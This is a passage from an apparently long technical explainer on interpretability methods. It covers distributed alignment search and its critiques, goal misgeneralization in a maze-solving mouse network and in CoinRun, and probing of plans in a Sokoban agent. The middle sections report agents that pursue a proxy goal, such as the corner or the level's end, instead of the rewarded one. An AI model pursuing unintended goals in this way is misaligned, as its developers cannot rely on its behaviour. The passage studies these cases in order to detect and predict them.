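The experimenter still has to find the part of the activations that carries $B$. Alpaca has 4,096 activations for each token at each layer, and $B$ could be spread over all of them. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds the part by training on the swaps themselves:

1. Run the network on the base and source inputs and record the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$ at one layer and token.
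2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix $R$, which describes the same activations in new coordinates.
3. Replace $k$ of the base run's new coordinates with the source run's, and rotate back. If $m$ is a list with a 1 for each coordinate to replace and a 0 for the rest, the patched state is

$$\tilde{h} = R^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot R h_b + m \odot R h_s\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries.

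4. Let the rest of the network run from $\tilde{h}$, and compare its answer with the *counterfactual label*, the answer that the causal model gives after the matching swap.
5. Adjust $R$ to make the counterfactual label more likely, leaving the network's own weights fixed, and repeat with other pairs.

In the original method, the experimenter had to try different values of $k$. Wu and colleagues introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns $k$. It starts with the entries of $m$ between 0 and 1 and gradually pushes each one toward 0 or 1. Where the search succeeded, each variable needed only 5–10% of the coordinates.

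A probe's direction takes less computation to find and could serve as the part to swap, but a probe is trained only to read a variable. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tested this on a hidden Markov model, a process whose true state must be inferred from what it emits, and reports that moving activations along the directions of an ordinary least-squares probe had almost no effect on the network's output. With a suitable penalty on large weights, the probe's effect on the output came close to that of DAS, although the probe read the variable much less accurately. DAS is still in use. For example, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies it to how language models keep track of people's pronouns.

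### How well each causal model matched Alpaca

Wu and colleagues searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers at each token from the price to the end of the prompt. The table gives the highest IIA for each causal model, with the approximate score of a random rotation for comparison.

| Causal model | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-bound check only | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Lower-bound and upper-bound checks | 0.86 | 0.50 |
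| Distance from the midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket as a single unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The causal models with boundary checks matched Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85, which is roughly the most one can expect when the causal model is always right and the network isn't. The score can go slightly higher because a swap sometimes pushes a run that was heading for a wrong answer toward the right one. Swaps worked best around layer 10 at a token shortly after the price, and in later layers at the final token. They worked much less well at the tokens in between. The team interprets this to mean that Alpaca completes the checks early and later copies the results to the place where it produces its answer.

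The other two models are worse, but their accuracy is still 40–50% of the way from a random rotation's to Alpaca's. A middling score can come from a variable that is right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained a small language model to compute "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$" from three true-or-false conditions. At one early location, DAS appeared to find the final answer with an IIA of about 0.78. They then grouped the inputs by which swaps worked in both directions. In the main group, $o_1$ and $o_2$ were seldom both true, so the answer was usually just $o_3$. A feature that tracked only $o_3$ was enough to score well there, and the average did not show that it failed on the other inputs.

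On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered incorrectly, the causal model with both boundary checks still had an IIA of 0.71. Alpaca may therefore use the same variables when it fails, which is one reason to try using them to predict a network's errors.

### Patching can open an unused pathway

DAS looks for a swap that changes the answer as predicted. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a swap can succeed through a pathway that the network does not normally use. When DAS swaps a single direction $v$ of length 1, the patched state is

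$$\tilde{h} = h_b + (v^{\top}h_s - v^{\top}h_b)\,v.$$

The direction $v$ has two roles here. Inside the brackets, it measures how much the two runs differ, and outside them, it sets which way the patch pushes the activations. Different parts of $v$ can fill these roles. Suppose one part is *disconnected*, meaning that it differs between the runs but does not affect later layers, and the other is *dormant*, meaning that it would affect later layers but hardly varies on normal inputs. Swapping either part alone would not change the output. When $v$ combines them, the difference in the disconnected part pushes the activations along the dormant part, which changes the output.

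Makelov and colleagues give the example of a network with three hidden values. For an input $x$, the hidden values are $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The signal travels through $h_3$, while $h_1$ is disconnected and $h_2$ is dormant. Swapping the component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $4 + 1 = 5$. The network would give the same output if its input were 5, but here $h_3$ has not changed, and $h_2$ has a value that no input can produce.

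They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an older language model. The model had to supply the final name in sentences where two people go somewhere and one of them, named a second time, gives something to the other. The right answer is the name that has appeared only once. Earlier research had found that the model keeps track of whether that name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8, a block that processes each token separately, contributes little to this. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for information about the name's position both inside this MLP and in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output and from which later layers read. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. Above 100%, the model preferred the wrong name on average.

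| Part copied from the source run | Inside the layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the effect hardly depends on the disconnected part. Every direction there is read by at least one later component, so "disconnected" here means not read by the three main components that copy names. Inside the MLP, most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, and copying everything makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect does not require the MLP to have learned anything about name order. At least three quarters of the dimensions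 inside this MLP have no influence on its output, so there are many possible disconnected directions.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, object to the term "illusion". They point out that $h_3$, the direction that does carry the signal in the three-value network, also has a disconnected part. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a swap along this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the correct explanation would also be an illusion by the same test.

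That result depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe their test as a swap of the whole direction, which amounts to scaling the vector back to length 1, and the output then reaches 5. But what remains of the misleading direction also produces 5 when scaled to length 1, because a network with one output responds to changes along only one direction. The three-value network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones. The reply is still right that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so an accurate direction may have a disconnected part too.

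Wu and colleagues also argue that the search for an MLP direction failed, because the direction it found changed only 4.2% of the answers in a model that does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that removes nearly half of the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. They also found MLP directions that did change answers, including one that made a larger model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues make the stronger objection that each direction in this experiment was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it only had to return the source run's answer.

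Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how patching part of a state can have a larger effect than patching all of it. They prove that if a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching everything. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the MLP, patching the learned part has an effect of 46.7% and patching everything has an effect of −8%, so the rest contributes about −55%. Makelov and colleagues had considered this description, in which two parts of the MLP normally cancel, and thought it unlikely to reflect how the model works.

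Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to how DAS is trained. Its usual objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a larger effect after the answer has changed, so training selects directions whose effects the rest of the state would cancel. For one movie-review sentence in a small language model, the learned direction moved the output three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Training DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, rather than maximize the effect, removed most of the excess across 14 models. A learned direction with a larger effect is therefore not necessarily a better account of the network.

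### A flexible enough map fits any procedure

An *alignment map* is the function that converts activations into the coordinates where the swap takes place. In DAS it is a rotation, so each variable occupies a flat subspace of the activations. The definition of causal abstraction does not require a rotation, and some features seem to be encoded along curves. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

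They proved that a perfect map then exists between any network and any algorithm, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer gives different activations for different inputs.
- At every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps fits the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

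Under the second and third assumptions, the activations identify the input, so the map can work out any variable of the algorithm from them, whether or not the network computes it. After a swap, the map can also convert the new values into activations that produce the required answer.

Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of language models available at many stages of training. The task was to complete a sentence with the right name, and the causal model had one variable, the order of the names. With a flexible map, IIA was nearly perfect for a 410-million-parameter model at every stage, including before training, when its weights were random. The model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The map also worked on two smaller models that never learned the task, so the fifth assumption is not always needed.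 In a separate experiment, a flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% on a small untrained network.

Hewitt and Liang found the same weakness in probes with a hidden layer. Restricting the map to rotations helps. In Pythia, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy during training. However, Sutter and colleagues could give no formal reason to prefer linear maps on this basis. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task. The choice of map therefore involves a *non-linear representation dilemma*, because a linear map can miss a variable that the network encodes along a curve, while a flexible map can find one that the network does not use.

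Testing the map on new inputs partly addresses this problem, because the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a map learned from some examples will work on others. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) suggests three other safeguards: assigning each variable its own separate part of the system, penalizing maps that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. It notes that these reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

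### Patched states that never occur naturally

A swap combines parts of two natural states into one that the network may never produce. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$. Taking the horizontal coordinate from a point at the right edge and the vertical coordinate from a point at the top gives a point at distance $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the center, outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such states *divergent*. For each of three common methods, including Boundless DAS on the price task, they found that patched activations differed from natural ones more than two samples of natural activations differed from each other.

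A divergence is harmless to claims about a network's behavior if later computation gives the same result without it. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a value, changing it from 2 to 5 doesn't change their output, even if 5 never occurs naturally alongside the rest of the state. The change could still invalidate a claim about the individual steps inside those layers.

Grant and colleagues describe two harmful kinds of divergence. In the first, the patch gives the expected answer through a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. They built a three-unit network that outputs class A if any unit is active and class B otherwise. The third unit is never active on natural inputs. They then added the average difference between the two classes to the activations for class B, a common way to turn one class into another. For one of the two class B inputs,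 the answer changed to A only because the third unit became active, so the patch did not show how the network normally recognizes class A. The misleading direction in Makelov and colleagues' MLP is a related case, because activations hardly vary along a dormant direction on normal inputs, so any large change along it is a divergence.

The second kind is a *dormant change*, which affects behavior only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a value that represents context to their network. The patched state gave the expected answer, A, when the context value was below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1 it gave C, which no natural state would do. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would have missed the change.

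To keep patched states closer to natural ones, they added a second term to the training objective of DAS. For each swap, they took natural inputs that already have the variable values the patched state should have, and averaged their activations to get a target $h_{CL}$. In the price task, if a swap should make both checks come out "yes", the target is the average over prompts whose price lies between the bounds. The combined objective is

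$$L = L_{\text{DAS}} + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \tilde{h} - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\tilde{h}, h_{CL})\right),$$

where $L_{\text{DAS}}$ is the usual objective, the cosine measures whether the two states point in the same direction, and $\varepsilon$ sets the weight of the new term. On the price task, small values of $\varepsilon$ reduced the divergence without lowering IIA.

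In artificial data with ten classes, the team trained DAS with a version of the new term alone, applied only to the coordinates that carry the variables. The divergence fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 0.99. Maps trained this way also worked better on classes spaced differently from the training classes, and maps with larger divergence in training tended to have lower IIA on these new classes. This is some evidence that divergence matters in practice, although the setting is very simple. However, the method doesn't distinguish harmful divergence from harmless divergence when reducing it, and a patched state close to the natural ones can still activate a hidden pathway.

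### Controls for a causal-abstraction claim

All three objections are reasons to test the map on inputs that differ from its training data. Wu and colleagues trained one map on the bracket from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars and tested it on the bracket from 2.51 to 5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the first and 0.95 on the second. They ran two more tests on the model with both boundary checks. One put irrelevant text before the prompt, and the other asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". IIA was 0.83 in both tests, compared with 0.86 originally. With the new answer words, the swaps became less effective mainly in the last layers at the final token, where Alpaca prepares the particular word it will output.

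Running the same search on an untrained network shows how much the search can achieve by itself. On a randomly initialized network with Alpaca's architecture, Boundless DAS reached up to 69% IIA, close to the 66% expected from always giving the most common answer. It could also make the network answer "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". A linear map can therefore exploit accidental structure in a large network, but these maps fell to 0% on the new prompts and on a second random network. Alpaca's results under the same changes are the best evidence that it really performs the boundary checks.

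Experimenters can detect inflated effects by comparing the learned swap with copying all activations at the same place, but only for pairs in which the causal model predicts the source run's own answer. The price example isn't such a pair, because copying everything at a late enough point would produce the source's "no", while swapping $B$ should produce "yes". Pairs like this are still useful because a map that merely copies the source's answer fails on them.

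Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched states diverge from natural ones and repeating the swaps in varied contexts. In the price task, some swaps also require a state that no prompt can produce. In the last row of the table of swaps, both checks come out "no", which would require a price both below the lower bound and above the upper one. This combination has no natural activations, so the target $h_{CL}$ does not exist. Scoring these swaps separately would show whether a high IIA also holds for combinations of values that the network can encounter.

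## A maze-solving network trained to reach cheese

The toy Pong agent followed the paddle because following the paddle and following the ball had always led to the same moves in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately created the same ambiguity in real networks. In one of their games, a mouse runs through a maze to a piece of cheese, which in training was always in or near the top-right corner. Running to the cheese and running to the corner therefore earned much the same reward. After training, the researchers put the cheese elsewhere to see whether the network had learned to run to the cheese or to the corner.

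Langosco and colleagues were looking for *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a goal other than the rewarded one. A mouse that runs straight to an empty corner can still solve mazes, unlike one that bumps into walls. To distinguish these cases formally, they compare the probability of the agent's path $z$ under a mixture of goal-seeking policies, $p_{\text{agt}}(z)$, with its probability under a mixture of arbitrary policies, $p_{\text{dev}}(z)$. They classify low reward together with $p_{\text{agt}}(z) > p_{\text{dev}}(z)$ as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-seeking policy. The probability was 0.07 for the path of a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

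The team trained fifteen maze networks, placing the cheese for network $n$ at random within the top-right $n \times n$ squares. When the cheese was always in the corner square during training, the mouse later ignored it anywhere else. Larger regions made the mouse more likely to reach cheese in new places, but the corner still had some influence on its behavior until the region was quite large.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of the network with the 5×5 region. As far as they knew, nobody had located the representation of a goal inside a trained policy network before. The network has 3.5 million parameters, receives an image of the whole maze, and chooses between four moves and staying put. When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the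 corner. It very rarely gets stuck somewhere else, according to *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later project on the same network.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The network is convolutional, so each layer produces a stack of grids, called *channels*, that roughly keep the layout of the image. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels of 16×16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around a maze and looked at how the grids changed. In channel 55, positive values appeared at the spot corresponding to the cheese. They found 11 such channels by eye, so the cheese's position can be read from this layer without a probe.

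To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced their activations with those from a run on another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, this should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. They measured the effect at the *decision square*, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at that square changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

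A second measure gives a less favorable result. It averages the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes and includes other channels for comparison.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, picked at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese matters only for the cheese-tracking channels, as it should. But about 70% of their effect remains when the cheese has not moved. Mini and colleagues concede that position matters less than one would expect if these channels carried only the position of the cheese.

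### Redirecting the mouse

Mini and colleagues then gave the network a false cheese location by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at the grid position corresponding to a target square. They let the rest of the computation run, and the mouse often went toward the target and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this across whole mazes, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and computed

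$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

where $a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}$ are the moves on the shortest path to the target and $s_i$ is the situation before each move. On 13×13 mazes, $P$ averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, with a strength of +1.0 each. They had tuned both strengths to make the effect as large as possible.

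These averages are typical probabilities per step, so they do not mean that the mouse arrives 65% or 70% of the time. At 0.647 per step, it would complete a ten-step path without a single deviation about 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 about 2.6%. (The real chance of arriving may be much higher, because the mouse can correct a wrong move and because the averages mix easy and hard targets.)

The mouse was hardest to steer to targets far from the route between the start and the top-right corner. It sometimes ignored an edited target, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. This suggests that the channels carry the position of the cheese, and that other parts of the network determine whether the mouse goes there or to the corner. If so, the edit changes a possible destination and does not specify the mouse's moves, as an edit to a plan would.

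Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that they did not find. They are probably right, since going from one channel to eleven had already helped, but the gap may also exist because raising one number in an otherwise unchanged grid only crudely imitates the channels' activations when the maze contains cheese. Copying all 11 channels from a run with cheese on the target square, and scoring the result with $P$, would distinguish the two explanations. If the gap remained, the missing information would have to be outside those channels. The replacement test did copy natural activations, but it was scored by how often a move changed, so its results can't be compared with these.

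### Subtracting the cheese

Another intervention uses a *cheese vector*, the difference that the cheese makes to this layer when the mouse is at its starting square:

$$v = h(\text{maze with cheese}) - h(\text{same maze without cheese}).$$

Mini and colleagues subtracted $v$ from the activations at every step. In 100 mazes, this substantially lowered the probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square.

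When the mouse is at its starting square, subtracting $v$ leaves exactly the activations of the maze without cheese. All later layers depend on the image only through this layer, so the network is guaranteed to act as if there were no cheese. The evidence therefore comes from the other squares, where the same vector still works after the mouse has moved. In some mazes, subtracting $v$ had the same effect as hiding the cheese from view, but in at least one it did not.

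The vector appears to represent the presence of cheese at a particular location rather than how strongly the cheese attracts the mouse. A vector computed in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector instead of subtracting it did not make the mouse more likely to choose the cheese, as it should have if the vector represented the strength of the attraction.

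Mini and colleagues also built a vector for the corner by comparing each maze with a version in which the mouse could get further into the top right. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. The network therefore has some representation of each goal that can change its behavior, but neither vector can shift the choice between the goals in both directions.

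### When the mouse chooses the cheese

To study the choice itself, Mini and colleagues ran the network on 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the outcome from three distances and tested it on mazes not used in the fitting.

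| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| Without the distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

The regression removes a little over a third of the errors. Most of the gain comes from the distance between the cheese and the corner. The closer the cheese is to its old location, the more likely the mouse is to go for it. Mini and colleagues also emphasize the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. This distance shouldn't matter to a mouse that has to follow the corridors, so they suggest that cheese attracts the mouse more when it looks close. The evidence for this is weaker. Leaving that distance out lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point,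 and its coefficient was zero or had the opposite sign in 4 of the 13 networks they compared. The coefficients for the other two distances had the expected sign in all 13.

The regression uses distances on the map of the maze, not the network's activations. Its weights are fitted to thousands of runs with the cheese in unfamiliar places.

### CoinRun and Pong

Langosco and colleagues found a more extreme case in CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end, though it still picked up many coins that happened to be in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, and suggests that the trained agent may only have been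 better at surviving.

Langosco and colleagues largely fixed the problem by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the last 20% of each level was also enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. The maze network's training included some variation of this kind too, with the cheese placed among 25 squares, but the network was still drawn to the corner.

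CoinRun also provides an internal quantity that is easy to read but misleading about what the agent will do. The agent's network outputs both an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. The critic helps train the actor but plays no part in choosing moves afterwards. Its estimate was highest at the wall at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. An agent seeking the critic's highest estimate would have stopped there, but the actor had learned to move right, and the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

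In Pong, training never separated the height of the ball from the height of the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that agents came to rely on the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more dependable signal. Their test of hiding the opponent has a weakness, because it removes something the agents had always seen. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe a version that keeps the opponent visible but freezes it whenever the ball is moving toward the agent, so the paddle no longer follows the ball. Performance drops in this version too, which is better evidence that the agents were following the paddle.

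Blüml and colleagues tested such changes in 15 Atari games, including Pong, and most of the changes made the game easier. People who had practiced the original for 10 to 15 minutes did better on the changed version in 13 of the games. The most robust of the standard deep networks lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15. Agents of this type therefore often seem to rely on a feature that merely accompanies the right one, although a drop in score alone does not show which feature.

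### Predicting goals from the training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict such choices without examining the network's internals. They trained 298 agents to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, in 8×8 mazes. Some agents trained on one goal, others on two in succession, and many had a second, unrewarded object in the maze. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first over 100 episodes per pair. Some of the objects had a color or shape that no agent had trained on as a goal.

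The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent, based on three quarters of the pairs, and used the scores to predict the preferred object in the remaining pairs. Excluding near ties, they were right 89.7% of the time. Crosses had the strongest effect on the choices, and black, the color of the walls, had the weakest. Shape usually mattered more than color, but this is not a safe general rule, even for networks of this kind. An agent trained on red diamonds chose mostly by whether an object was red, and in an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a network trained on yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

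Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the preference for that feature at the expense of the new one. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to prefer red more strongly but developed only a weak preference for crosses.

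Brown and Young's model accounts for these effects with a few equations. It gives each object a value $v$, the sum of the values of its color and shape, and the probability of choosing an object is proportional to $e^{v}$, with a value of 0 for reaching neither. Training on a goal $g$ raises the goal's value to a fixed level $c$. The value of any other object $o$ changes by

$$\Delta v_o = (c - v_g)\,\frac{K(o,g)}{K(g,g)},$$

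where $v_g$ is the goal's value before this stage of training and $K(o,g)$ measures how similar the two objects are to the network. Brown and Young estimated the similarities, $c$ and the starting values from the agents' choices, using 57 numbers for all 298 agents.

With their estimates, $c$ is 1.43. For an agent trained on red crosses alone, a blue cross has a value of 0.57 and a red ring −1.34. In a maze with both, the agent should reach the blue cross first 58% of the time, the red ring first 9% of the time, and neither 33% of the time. The factor $c - v_g$ explains why a shared feature reduces learning about a new one. Training on red diamonds first raises the value of red crosses about halfway to $c$, which leaves only half as much to learn in the second stage.

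The table compares versions of the model by their prediction error, the average KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, where 0 is perfect.

| Model | Fitted and tested on all agents | Fitted on one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
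| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Even an additive model fitted directly to each agent's own choices would have an error of 0.125, so 0.151 is close to the best this kind of model can do. The error rose only to 0.153 when Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories. The full model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs that were not near ties, or 79.0% when they left out episodes where the agent reached neither object. Ignoring the order of the stages hardly affects the predictions, but ignoring the first stage makes them much worse.

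The second column shows the most demanding test, in which the model had to predict the choices of agents with two goals using data only from agents with one. The model passed, but the setting was simple, with one type of network, one type of maze, and a single training run for each history.

### Forecasts and explanations

The work on the maze network mostly explained its off-distribution choices after the fact. Mini and colleagues already knew that the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and they identified the channels by watching them respond to cheese in unfamiliar places. The channels did allow one kind of forecast, because raising an activation at a given spot tends to send the mouse there, even in a new maze. But only the regression on distances predicted whether the mouse would choose the cheese or the corner in an unedited maze. To improve on it, a quantity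 found in the activations would have to predict that choice with more than 82.4% accuracy, preferably using only mazes from the training distribution. The position of the cheese is not enough, because the mouse sometimes ignores it.

In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues did analyze an agent's internals first. They saw from a readable agent's rules that it relied on the opponent's paddle, and then they hid the opponent. But their prediction for ordinary deep networks was only an analogy with that agent.

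Brown and Young made the most accurate forecasts without using any activations. Their method needs many agents of the same kind, with known training histories and recorded choices, to estimate the 57 numbers. A developer with only one large agent can't use it directly, and would have to get the same information from inside the network or from tests in which the correlated features vary independently.

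## A Sokoban agent that forms plans without being given a model

The cheese channels in the maze network encode where an object is now. A network might also encode what it plans to do, and reading that plan would be a more direct way to predict its behavior. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for such a plan in a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Its training was *model-free*, meaning that it learned from rewards alone, with no separate module for predicting the results of its moves and no built-in search procedure.

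### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, an agent walks around an 8×8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets, and must get every box onto a target. It pushes a box by walking into it, but it can't pull a box or push two at once. The agent can't move a box out of a corner, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

The network is a DRC (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, and each layer has a memory, the *cell state*, with 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times. Each run is called a *tick*, and the memory carries over between ticks and between moves. After Bush and colleagues trained the network on 250 million moves, it solved 97.3% of new levels.

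In this study, an agent counts as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result. The method is to probe the agent for the pieces of a plan, watch the plan form, and then edit it to see whether the agent's behavior changes to match.

### Reading a plan from the board

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, and probed for two concepts. *Agent approach direction* is the direction of the agent's next step onto a square, and *box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The labels come from the agent's later behavior, so the experimenters could assign them only after an episode ended.

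Each linear probe received only the 32 numbers for one square at one layer. Since most squares have the label "never", the team used F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. At layer 2, the probe for box pushes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on the four directions, and the probe for agent steps scored 0.82 or 0.83. A probe given the 3×3 patch of the board around the square scored no more than 0.42 for box pushes. A linear probe could hardly work out a route from so small a patch, so this baseline is easy to beat. But probes on networks from early in training also did worse, which suggests that the architecture alone does not supply the information.

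The network does not seem to store its plan as a list of moves. Probes that saw a layer's entire cell state had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square probes, but they predicted the action one to ten moves ahead only slightly better than probes that saw the board.

Bush and colleagues then displayed the probes' readings for the whole board after each tick. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met, and often several routes grew at once. In one level, the first reading showed a box going down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box. Later readings showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, two boxes started with routes to the same target, and one route later switched to another target. These examples come from levels designed to make plans easy to see. They show that the readings can change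 in sensible ways, but not how often they do.

### Making the agent take the long way round

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. They steered the network by adding the probe's vector $w_k$ for a class $k$, such as "left" or "never", to the cell state $g$ at one square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

The experiment used two sets of 200 levels, each made from 25 designs in eight orientations. In the first set, the agent could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one. In the second, three boxes were next to targets, and the agent could push the fourth to its target by a short route or a long one. Without an edit, the agent took the short route.

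In each edit, the researchers added the "never" vector to the squares on the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector to the square at the start of the long route, until the agent stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar length.

| Layer edited | Agent route, probe vectors | Agent route, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
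|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors varied widely. For agent routes at layer 3, the standard deviation across five sets was 37.9 points, larger than the average. Some random vectors probably disrupted the short route enough to leave the long one as the only option. Blocking a route therefore takes less precision than one might infer from the probe vectors' success rates, so the gap between the two columns better measures what the probes found.

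### Why edits to box routes fail more often

No single experiment settles this, but several results suggest possible reasons. One is that the "never" vectors, which make up half of the edit, have less influence on box routes. When Bush and colleagues left them out and added only the direction vectors, success fell much more for agent routes than for box routes. They suggest that the network plans the agent's path largely by avoiding squares marked "never", and relies less on this when it plans where to push a box.

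Another possible reason is that the plan exists at all three layers and the edit changes only one. The most accurate probes for box pushes were at layer 2, but the edits worked best at layer 3. Bush and colleagues found a clearer mismatch in a related network with nine layers and one tick per move. Box probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but edits at layer 6 were much more successful. They hypothesize that the network revises its box plans at layer 6 and that the neighboring layers only represent them. If so, editing a neighboring layer would leave the plan at layer 6 unchanged.

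A box route is also harder to carry out than a walking route. The agent has to reach the correct side of the box before every change of direction, so a new box route requires a new walking route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level, and a mistaken push can make the level unsolvable, whereas a walking mistake only adds a few steps.

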